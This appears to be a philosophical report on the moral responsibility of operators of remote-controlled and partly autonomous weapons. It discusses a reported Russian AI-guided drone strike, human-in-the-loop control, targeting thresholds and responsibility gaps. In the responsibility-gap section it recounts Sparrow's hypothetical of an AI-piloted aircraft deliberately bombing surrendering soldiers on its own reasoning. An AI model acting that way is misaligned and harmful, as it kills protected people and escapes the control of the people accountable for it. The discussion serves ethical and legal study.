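# The moral responsibility of the human operator of remote-controlled and partly autonomous weapons

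## What does the operator decide, and what does the weapon decide?

A remote-controlled weapon lets a person kill from a distance. A partly autonomous one also helps to find, choose or follow the target. In this report, "operator" means the person who controls, authorises or supervises such a weapon during an attack, not the commander who orders the attack or the developer who builds the weapon. When the weapon kills someone, the operator may be the person who chose to kill, one of several contributors, a supervisor who could have stopped it, or someone who merely takes the blame. The operator's moral responsibility depends largely on what they decided and what the software determined without them. In one recent case from Ukraine, this is hard to establish.

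### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded short of its target, scattering fragments. Three people died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and other outlets relayed its findings. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and during the last stretch of the flight onboard software picked the object to hit. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

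The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from its radio silence, hardware and code. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian-language outlet Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside them, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course, as well as code that they said listed the kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its product. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had also described a Molniya with a camera, a computer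 and no control antenna.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia was flying drones with this equipment against the city, but weaker evidence that this particular drone chose its own target. The analysis comes almost entirely from one side of the war, Ukrainian officials and experts, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. The reporters saw modules inside two drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can fly a pre-programmed route without choosing anything. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of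 civilians dying from a Russian drone with such a system.

Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, said that machines were making the decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If the reported account is right, both descriptions fit the facts. On that account, some people chose the petrol station, others had earlier chosen propane tanks as a kind of thing to attack, and the software matched one object in front of the camera to that kind.

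On this account the drone failed to get round a building, which is a flying error and may have had nothing to do with the choice of target. An operator with a live picture might have steered round the building, or broken off the attack on seeing people below. It is less clear that these operators would have done so, since they had already chosen a petrol station in a city as their target.

### The steps of an attack

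Armed forces break an attack into steps. In one common American version, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", somebody or something has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, authorise the attack, fire, and assess the result. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical paper on terminology, argue for describing autonomy step by step instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous. They think software that tracks an object a person has already identified is much less troubling than software that finds the object and hands it to a person to track.

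Four kinds of system divide the steps differently. A person steers and fires a tele-operated weapon from a distance. A decision-support system identifies or recommends targets, but a person decides whether to attack. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. (An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets.) The usual example is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, because incoming missiles leave little time for a person to make these decisions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The table gives a typical division of labour, but real systems vary, and the same battery may run in several modes.

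| Step | Tele-operated drone | Target-recommending system | Supervised air-defence battery | Autonomous weapon with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew searches with the drone's camera | Software sifts data and flags candidates | Radar and software detect incoming objects | Sensors search an area that people chose |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Software proposes, an analyst checks | Software classifies, the operator can question the result | Software matches an object to a profile that people wrote |
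| Track | Crew, often with software that holds the camera on the target | Software or a separate crew | Software | Software |
| Authorise | Commander or operator, for this target | Officer or commander, for this target | Commander, beforehand, for a class of threats; the operator can veto | Commander, beforehand, for a class of targets, an area and a period |
| Fire | Operator | Operator of a separate weapon | Software, unless the operator stops it | Software |
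| Assess | Crew, through the camera | Analysts | Operator, with sensor data | People, later, if they can observe the result |

The authorisation row changes most across the table. In the left-hand columns, a person approves an attack on a particular lorry or house, while in the right-hand columns, a person approves attacks on anything that fits a description. As a result, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

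The crew of the Israeli-made Harpy can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. The weapon circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, separates the decisions people make from those the weapon makes. People have already decided that active hostile radars are legitimate targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon collects the signals, tests the match and singles out the emitter, so no person decides to attack that particular radar. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, leaves more of the decision to software. Its software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares what the bomb's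 camera picks up with those learned features, which serve as proxies for the legally relevant facts.

Sari's larger point is that selecting a target involved several decisions even before software was used. In NATO's procedure, political guidance limits the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then locate candidates, study them, check the intelligence, confirm that each is lawful and rank them. Immediately before firing, the crew must still confirm that they are aiming at the listed target. Even in an attack with no autonomy, then, there are several correct answers to the question of who chose the target.

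### Why "in the loop" says so little

Soldiers and diplomats often describe this division of decisions in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if no one can intervene. An in-the-loop weapon that automates tasks such as tracking or guidance is called semi-autonomous. By the defence ministry's account, reported in Outlook India, Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are of this kind, because the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command, and the drone then guides itself to the target.

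Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal classes, and they describe where a person stands in the attack sequence, not how much the person decides there. A bill before the U.S. Congress, for example, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that a human operator has previously selected, but allows the weapon itself to acquire, track and identify potential targets and cue them to the operator. One operator in the loop might watch a compound for two days, talk to analysts and choose a moment when the street is empty, while another might press a key when a box appears around a vehicle on a screen. How much each decides depends on what they could see apart from the machine's suggestion, how long they had, and whether they could realistically refuse. The same is true of a person on the loop, whose veto gives them very little control if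 it lapses in two seconds. A place in the sequence is therefore not enough for "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough control over a weapon for its effects to reflect their judgment and be traceable to them.

Definitions of "autonomous weapon" vary just as much. The US Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon can be autonomous even with a person on the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development. Lundgren and Wood reply in effect that armies have had them for decades under the department's wording, which covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines. The disagreement is about which weapons count as autonomous, not about which weapons armies own.

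In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or needlessly cruel, agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports. During the talks, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair explained how the text distinguishes target selection by people from selection by a weapon. If the people carrying out an attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, they have done the selecting. If they have picked only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

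The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to place on either side of that line. The operators may have chosen one petrol station, including its tanks, and left the software to choose only where on the site to aim. Or the drone may have been ready to dive on any propane tank its camera detected nearby, in which case the operators chose only a type of target and an area. The published evidence does not show which happened, but the operators decided more in the first case.

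### The people around the weapon

Few operators work alone. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, quotes the Pentagon's definition of an operator, "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system", which could cover several people in the same control room. On a large armed drone, a pilot flies and usually releases the weapon, while a sensor operator works the camera and often holds the laser on the target. Analysts, sometimes on another continent, study the video and other intelligence and report what they think it shows. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a proposed attack would be lawful, but does not normally order it. The commander decides whether the attack goes ahead and on what terms. The developer chose, perhaps years earlier, which objects the software can recognise and the confidence threshold for reporting a match.

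Israel's armed forces say that when they use data-processing tools in attacks, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Even with three human stages, there can be very little independent checking if each stage relies on the one before.

### What the law asks them to judge

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect the incidental civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions in attack requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

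All of these need facts about a particular place at a particular time, and a target profile may not contain them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers. The bus was a military objective only through its use, unlike a tank or a warship, which is one by its nature. Software that recognises buses cannot tell from the vehicle's shape that this use has ended. Likewise, if a propane tank at a petrol station is ever a lawful target, that is because of what somebody is doing or intends to do with it, which a picture of the propane tank does not show.

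According to Sari's Lieber Institute post, the ICRC holds that before activating an autonomous weapon, people must make the legal judgment for every strike it might carry out, because they cannot delegate such judgments to a machine. Sari objects that verification applies to the specific object under attack, and at activation there is no specific object yet. Either the weapon does part of the verifying or no such weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC itself does not conclude that all such weapons are unlawful.

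Sari seems right that nobody can verify an object that nobody has picked out. But this does not mean that the software has exercised judgment in the operator's place. It has compared a signal with a profile, and whether that comparison is good enough depends on how well people chose the profile and the area. Sari also insists that the law's obligations always fall on human beings.

### Responsible in what sense?

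"Responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about operators often use different ones. Suppose a drone crew fires on a lorry that an analyst has marked as carrying ammunition. The lorry is carrying flour, and the driver dies.

The operator who released the missile is causally responsible for the death because her action helped to bring it about. A faulty sensor can also be causally responsible, so causal responsibility alone does not establish blame. The analyst's role gave him a duty to check where the lorry had been loaded. If he skipped the check, he failed in that duty, even if the missile had missed. The operator is answerable, meaning that an investigator can ask why she fired and she owes an explanation, which may be a good one. She is blameworthy if she saw the flour sacks and fired anyway, because blame depends on what a person knew or should have known and on what she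 could control. Legal liability concerns what a court or a state may impose. The state might compensate the driver's family even if no individual deserves blame. An operator might also deserve blame for something no court can punish.

An operator's moral status here means their standing as a moral agent in the decision to use force, that is, as someone who can recognise moral reasons, act on them and be held to account. (Philosophers more often use "moral status" for whether a being's interests count, which is not in doubt for operators.) In Lundgren and Wood's view, the weapon has no such standing, because machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any morally or legally relevant way. If so, "the weapon decides" is shorthand for a process that people started. Operators remain moral agents whatever weapon they use, but how much they decide varies, and it may be very little. They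 may direct a whole attack, accept or reject a suggestion, have a few seconds in which to press stop, or have typed in a description of a target the day before.

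## When is an operator to blame for a wrongful killing?

Suppose an operator is watching a road through a drone's camera. Software puts a box around a white van and displays an 87% probability that the driver is a combatant. The van will reach a tunnel in eight seconds. She approves the strike, a missile hits the van, and the driver turns out to have been a plumber on his way to a job.

He had done nothing to make himself a target, so killing him was wrong. But whether the operator is to blame depends on what else she could see, what she knew about the software, what her commander had told her, and whether she could have let the van go.

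### Control, knowledge and coercion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a person deserves blame only if she meets both a control condition and a knowledge condition. Freedom from coercion is part of the control condition, but it merits separate treatment because someone acting under a threat may understand the situation and fully control her movements.

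An operator is to blame for a wrongful killing only if she is aware of certain things. She must know what she is doing under a suitable description. If she believes she is taking part in a simulation, for example, she does not know that she is firing at a man. She must also understand what makes the act morally serious and have some idea of its consequences. Some philosophers add that she must believe she has an alternative, such as declining the strike. Carolina Sartorio argues instead that people can be blameworthy even if they believe they have no alternative, as long as that belief does not interfere with their deliberation.

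How far the operator meets the knowledge condition depends on what her screen shows. If she could see only a box and a score, she had little chance of discovering that the driver was a plumber. If she could also see a ladder on the roof and a plumbing firm's name on the door, she had evidence against the score and ignored it. Although a wrongful death can occur with nobody to blame for it, some philosophers think an operator can also be to blame when the death was not wrongful. Suppose she is convinced the driver is a plumber and fires out of spite, but he happens to be a combatant. Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman would still blame her, because in their view blame depends on whether a person believes she is doing wrong.

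How far coercion excuses the operator depends on what she risks by refusing. She has a weak excuse if she risks only a reprimand, and a much stronger one if an officer is pointing a pistol at her. Even then, her excuse may not be complete. The philosopher David Rodin has argued that duress never fully excuses a wrongful killing.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza give the most influential account of the control condition in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". A person has it when the mechanism that produces her action is her own and responds to reasons. A "mechanism" is whatever process in her produces the action, such as deliberation or habit.

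*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out how much responsiveness the account requires. The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral. With the same mechanism in different circumstances, the person must recognise sufficient reasons to act differently in an understandable pattern of cases. For example, someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If she could see that but not that $6 million would also be too much, the pattern would make no sense. The mechanism must also be weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one possible case she recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

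We can test the operator's responsiveness to reasons by keeping her way of deciding fixed and changing what she faces. For example, the score might be 30%, the vehicle might be a school bus, or the commander might cancel the attack. If she would notice such things in a sensible pattern, and would hold fire because of at least one of them, she is responsive enough. But suppose she has approved two hundred strikes this month and now presses the key before looking. If she would have pressed it whatever was on the screen, she lacks guidance control at that moment, though she may still be to blame for letting the habit form.

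An operator can have guidance control even if she could not have prevented the death. Suppose that, unknown to her, a backup program would have released the missile if she had refused. She approves the strike for her own reasons, and the program never runs. She still guided her action and may be responsible for it, although the victim would have died anyway.

The mechanism behind the operator's decision must also be her own. On Ovenden's account in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, this means she has to see herself as the agent of what that kind of process produces. An army seems unlikely to relieve its operators of responsibility by teaching them to think of the software as the killer, because the condition applies to kinds of process. An operator who regards her ordinary deliberation as her own cannot disown it when she approves one particular attack.

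Todd and Tognazzini think the guidance control account counts some people as responsible who are not. They imagine Tony, who can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you. His mechanism responds to reasons in general, so he appears to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him, because he could not recognise the one reason that applied. One fix they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the actual reason against what she does.

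That amendment matters when time is short. Our operator responds well to low scores and cancelled orders, but in eight seconds she could not zoom in and read the lettering on the van. She probably has guidance control on the original account, but she may not on the amended one, because the lettering was the reason to hold fire and she had no chance to see it. With two minutes, she would have control on both accounts. One could instead treat the unread lettering as a failure of knowledge, with much the same result. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the philosophical basis of meaningful human control to this theory, and it also counts having enough time for an informed choice as part of control.

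Still, having only eight seconds to decide does not by itself excuse the operator for approving the strike. It explains why she did not check the van, but she could have let the time run out. The same time limit excuses her far more if the software fires unless she stops it.

### When ignorance is the operator's own fault

Suppose the software often mistakes pipes on a roof rack for rocket tubes, and the operator did not know this. If her unit never told anyone, she has a good excuse, and the people who trained her bear some responsibility. If the unit held a briefing on the problem and she skipped it, her ignorance seems to be her own fault. Skipping the briefing would be what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that her later conduct is wrong.

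It is hard to say when a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant, is blameworthy. An operator might skip a briefing because she thinks it will repeat last month's. She does not know that skipping it is wrong, so we have to ask whether she is to blame for that ignorance, which may itself result from an earlier act. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that she is to blame only if this chain leads back to something she did while believing that, all things considered, she should not. Few careless people have done such a thing. If they are right, we should very rarely blame operators for killings that result from ignorance, and the same is true of almost everyone else who does wrong through ignorance.

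Most philosophers think this argument fails, though they disagree about why. William FitzPatrick says the chain can also end in a vice, such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, if we could reasonably have expected the person to do better. Neil Levy replies that this expectation is unreasonable if the person's own beliefs and values gave her no reason to act differently. An operator who sincerely thought the briefing pointless could not have reasoned her way into attending it. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes another rival view, attributionism, on which ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. On that view, we should ask whether the operator would have gone to the briefing if she had cared more about the people in the vans.

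Blame for forgetting is harder to explain in any of these ways. George Sher describes a mother who forgets the family dog in a hot car while she sorts out an unexpected crisis at her children's school. She bears the dog no ill will and made no earlier decision that was clearly wrong, but many people blame her. Sher's explanation is that she should and could have remembered. Similarly, an operator might hear at the start of a shift that plumbers are working in the district, and forget six hours later. Sher would ask whether the demands of the shift were heavy enough to excuse the operator.

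FitzPatrick and Sher seem closer to the truth about operators than Rosen and Zimmerman. Someone who accepts the job of approving strikes also accepts a duty to know how the software fails, and she can fall short of that duty without consciously deciding to.

These arguments assume a kind of ignorance that the operator in the van case did not have. Someone who presses a button that he takes for a light switch has no idea that he might hurt anyone, but the operator saw a reading of 87%, which meant a 13% chance that the driver was not a combatant. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who acts despite such doubt can be blameworthy even if the doubt is not her fault, because uncertainty about serious harm calls for restraint. The operator's defense, "I didn't know he was a civilian," is therefore true but does not excuse her, and she needs to show that the risk was worth taking.

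### What an 87% score leaves open

Whether the risk was worth taking depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is a combatant. Count the harm of sparing a combatant as 1 and the harm of killing an innocent person as *w*. If the operator strikes, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If she holds fire, it is *p*. Striking does less expected harm only when (1 − *p*) × *w* < *p*, which rearranges to:

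*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If killing an innocent is five times as bad as sparing a combatant, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, and a score of 87% passes. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and the same score fails. The score stops passing when this ratio, *w*, exceeds about 6.7. The operator cannot determine from the camera footage or the software whether *w* is above or below 6.7, because *w* is a moral judgement.

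Usually someone else has already made that judgement. If a commander or developer has set the box to turn green at 85%, for example, that setting amounts to a *w* of about 5.7, even if nobody thought of it that way. If the operator has good reason to believe that people chose the setting carefully for cases like this one, she can reasonably give it some weight. If she knows only that green means "approve", she is relying on a moral judgement that she has never examined.

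The formula also leaves out the possibility of waiting. Suppose a longer look would settle who the driver is, but the van might escape in the meantime. With *w* at 5, striking at once has an expected harm of 0.13 × 5, or 0.65. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.87 multiplied by the chance of escape. Waiting is better unless that chance is above roughly 75%, even though the score passes the threshold for a strike. The tunnel matters so much in the example because it makes escape likely.

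This reasoning assumes that the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the drivers who receive a score of 87% are combatants. If the true figure is 70%, the strike fails at *w* = 5 and passes only if *w* is below about 2.3. Calibration can also vary from place to place. Suppose developers tested the software where half the drivers were combatants, and the army then uses it in a town where one driver in ten is. If the same signs appear on the screen and are equally strong evidence in both places, the real probability that the driver is a combatant is about 43%.

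An operator cannot check in eight seconds whether a system's confidence scores are reliable. If nobody warned her that they might not be, the fault lies mainly with the people who validated the software or moved it to a new place without checking it again. If she knew that several recent high-scoring targets had turned out to be civilians, she had reason to distrust the score. Nicholas Carroll's *Moral Machines on the Battlefield* (2026), published on the Australian defence site The Forge, describes an operator who trusts a system's high confidence under time pressure, and recommends teaching personnel how such systems commonly fail and what overconfidence looks like. That training would make better decisions possible and leave operators with less of an excuse.

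### Objections to weighing lives this way

The formula can permit an operator to fire at someone who is probably innocent, which is an uncomfortable result. Suppose that the driver, if he is a combatant, is taking a bomb to a crowded barracks. If sparing such a combatant would be twice as bad as killing an innocent person, *w* is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 33%.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues against what he calls the "Balancing Approach", on which the certainty a soldier needs varies with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. At a seminar with Al-Hakim the same year, Haque argued that balancing leaves out the moral difference between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposed a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before they use lethal force. A defender of the formula can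 partly answer this by choosing a high *w*, which is one way to represent killing as worse than letting die. But a high *w* does not set a minimum, because large enough stakes on the other side will always lower the threshold.

Those who accept a minimum disagree about where to set it. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, proposes a preponderance of the evidence, which in law usually means more likely than not. A score of 87% would meet that standard. The reply also argues that counting the difference between doing and allowing harm again, above the minimum, is double-counting. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers a much stricter standard, equivalent to the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials, and concludes that the threshold approach cannot overcome its problems. One difficulty is that a minimum of 90% in the van case would require the operator to let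 the suspected bomber through at 89%, however many people were in the barracks. In their legal study *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss also reject a single fixed threshold and prefer an assessment of the situation.

The driver could also object that even a perfectly calibrated score is based on people who resemble him. Nobody looked at him in particular, and he died because of what other people with similar vans or phone records had done. This objection has force, but it goes too far if it rules out all evidence from resemblance. A rifle on a man's shoulder is evidence only because people who carry rifles in a war zone are often combatants. The objection is stronger when the score rests on weak associations that the operator cannot inspect.

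In his work on risky killing, Lazar argues that a killing wrongs the victim more seriously the more likely it was that the victim was not liable to be killed, meaning that he had not lost his right against attack. Lazar distinguishes the seriousness of this wrong from the killer's blame. If he is right, an operator who kills a civilian who was 87% likely to be liable wrongs him more seriously than one who kills a civilian who was 99% likely to be liable, whether or not either operator has an excuse.

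### Orders and the justice of the war

Now suppose that the commander orders the strike. If the operator has reason to think that the commander has seen intercepted messages from the van, she can treat the order as evidence and raise her estimate above 87%. If the commander is looking only at the same box and number as she is, the order adds no evidence, and she should not treat it as a second opinion.

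An order can also be a moral reason to act, apart from any information it carries. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, accepts that important and just institutions sometimes need people to carry out decisions they disagree with. A legal system could not work if officials enforced only the laws they liked. But he thinks such duties have limits: an official may not execute someone he knows to be innocent, even if his role demands it. By the same reasoning, an operator who has read the plumber's name on the van may not fire because a commander insists. (Whether obedience gives her a defence in court is a matter for the later section on how responsibility is divided.)

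The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that subjects who are unsure whether a war is just should follow their prince, because refusal risks handing the country to its enemies. In his 2007 article *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan argues that doubt instead favours refusal. One person's refusal will rarely decide a war. If she fights and the war is unjust, she kills innocent people, whereas if she refuses and it is just, she fails to stop others from killing. Most of us think the reason not to kill the innocent is significantly stronger than the reason to prevent others from killing them. Even if a replacement would do the same, her own reason not to kill is not substantially weaker.

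There is a long-running dispute about whether soldiers are responsible for the war itself. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that they are responsible only for how they fight and that "their war is not their crime". In his view, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill enemy soldiers, because each side threatens the other. He accepts that a bank robber who shoots a guard cannot plead self-defence, but he thinks soldiers are different because states conscript, deceive and pressure them, and they can seldom judge whether their cause is just.

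McMahan replies that these are excuses. They may show that we should not blame a soldier, but not that the soldier acts permissibly. The Open University's account of the dispute gives the example of someone who serves a poisoned drink with no reason to suspect it, and who does something wrong but is not to blame. McMahan also denies that soldiers lose their right not to be killed merely by defending their country against unjust attack.

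Walzer and McMahan disagree about whether the operator did wrong if the driver was a soldier resisting an invasion by her country. Walzer holds that she did nothing wrong in killing him, provided that she kept to the rules of war. McMahan holds that she killed a man who was innocent in the morally relevant sense, though she may have a partial or complete excuse. If the driver was a plumber, both agree that he was not a legitimate target, and both hold her accountable for how she fought.

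McMahan's view also changes the calculation, because what matters is whether the driver is liable to be killed, and being a combatant is not enough to make someone liable. Suppose the operator is 80% confident that her country's cause is just, and that enemy combatants are liable only if it is. The probability that the driver is liable stays at 87% on Walzer's view, but on McMahan's it is 0.87 × 0.8, or about 70%, which is below even the 83% threshold.

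David Estlund has objected that soldiers in a democracy can reasonably rely on their government's judgement, because the government has better information and decides through a democratic process. The Mises Institute's review of McMahan's book *Killing in War* (2009) sets out the objection. McMahan partly answers it in earlier articles, where he argues that governments have so often led soldiers into unjust wars, by deception or by mistake, that few soldiers may take their government's word at face value. He makes an exception for countries with a record like Switzerland's.

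McMahan seems right that having an excuse for an act doesn't make it permissible. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, since he believes that most soldiers who fight in unjust wars have at least a partial excuse. But how good an excuse is depends partly on what the person could reasonably have done to find out whether the war was just. An operator who had only eight seconds to think about the van still has time to think about the war when she goes home between shifts.

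## Can a wrongful killing leave nobody responsible?

When an operator has a good excuse for a wrongful killing, the blame often belongs to someone else, such as the trainers who never told her about a fault in the software. Some philosophers think that when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, because everyone involved could have a good excuse and the weapon itself is not the kind of thing we can blame. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

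### The argument for a gap

Traditionally, we hold the manufacturer or the operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this stops being fair once machines learn, because neither can then predict, even in principle, how the machine will behave. We could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible under our traditional ideas of responsibility.

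*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has given a confused order. The AI acts deliberately and for reasons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try when the pilot is an AI.

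1. We may use a weapon in war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the machine chose.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because we cannot punish it.
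5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So we may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that depend little on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

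Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons but finds it strange for a weapon that armies want because it chooses targets well. If the machine really does choose, the commander is held responsible for a decision she did not make.

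We could lock up or destroy the machine, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Some philosophers think we can sanction machines. Daniel Tigard, for example, suggests restricting what a harmful system may do or rewriting its code. That might well prevent another killing, but it sounds more like repair than punishment.

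Sparrow's first premise, that someone must be responsible, rests on respect for the people we kill. If nobody answers for their deaths, he says, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He also makes a practical argument: if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and wars will get worse. (Whether a machine's killing offends the victim's dignity even when someone does answer for it is a separate question, which comes up later.)

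Sparrow concedes that accidents happen in war and that sometimes there is nobody we could justly blame for a death. He regards such accidents as regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just war, but he doesn't want to ban every weapon that might cause one. His premise condemns only weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. A single death for which nobody is responsible therefore proves very little, because his conclusion requires such deaths to be common.

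Matthias and Sparrow also excuse the humans for somewhat different reasons. For Matthias, it is enough that nobody could predict what the machine would do. Sparrow adds that the machine acts on its own reasons, so its choice comes between the commander and the deaths. No current weapon is much like Sparrow's aircraft, and if Lundgren and Wood are right that machines only execute processes, his additional reason does not apply to current weapons, though the argument about prediction still might.

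Sparrow's case has no operator, because nobody was watching the aircraft. He thinks requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, since combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He also thinks a version of the problem arises even if a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft only as icons that software has labelled friend or foe. If the software labels an airliner as a foe and the pilot has no way to check, it is unclear whether we can blame the pilot for shooting it down.

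### Easy cases and hard cases

In most wrongful killings with autonomous weapons, somebody would be responsible. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, as when an engineer programs it to attack civilians. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. We can count negligence as an easy case too, because we know what somebody did wrong.

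Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a stretch of farmland, and it kills a farmer in a combine harvester. The commander is to blame if she knew that farmers had come back for the harvest, and the manufacturer is to blame if it hid failed tests. But suppose the manufacturer tested the weapon honestly on thousands of vehicles, including harvesters, and regulators checked the tests. The commander had good evidence that the area was empty, but dust and low evening light made this harvester look like a tank. It is then hard to say whether anyone is to blame.

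Oimann thinks that people often disagree about responsibility gaps because they are answering different questions. Some philosophers argue that there are no gaps because somebody always had a duty to design or test the weapon properly. But people who worry about gaps usually ask the narrower question of whether any individual who used the weapon is morally responsible afterwards for what it did. A manufacturer's duty to make a safe rifle, for example, does not determine whether a soldier should have fired it.

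Responsibility does not run out when many people share it, so the number of people involved does not cause the gap either. The next section discusses how they share it. Better records would not close the gap, though some writers hope they would. A perfect recording might show which patch of dust misled the weapon, but in the harvester case we already know that and still don't know whether anyone is responsible.

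Someone who rejects Sparrow's conclusion can either find a responsible person or deny that we need one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

### Child soldiers and bridges

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) also makes both arguments. It begins with Sparrow's comparison of intelligent machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make real choices, but they do not understand them well enough to be fully responsible. Sparrow infers that when children kill civilians, nobody is responsible, because their commanders do not control them. He thinks intelligent machines would likewise be too independent for us to blame their commanders, but not developed enough for us to blame the machines themselves.

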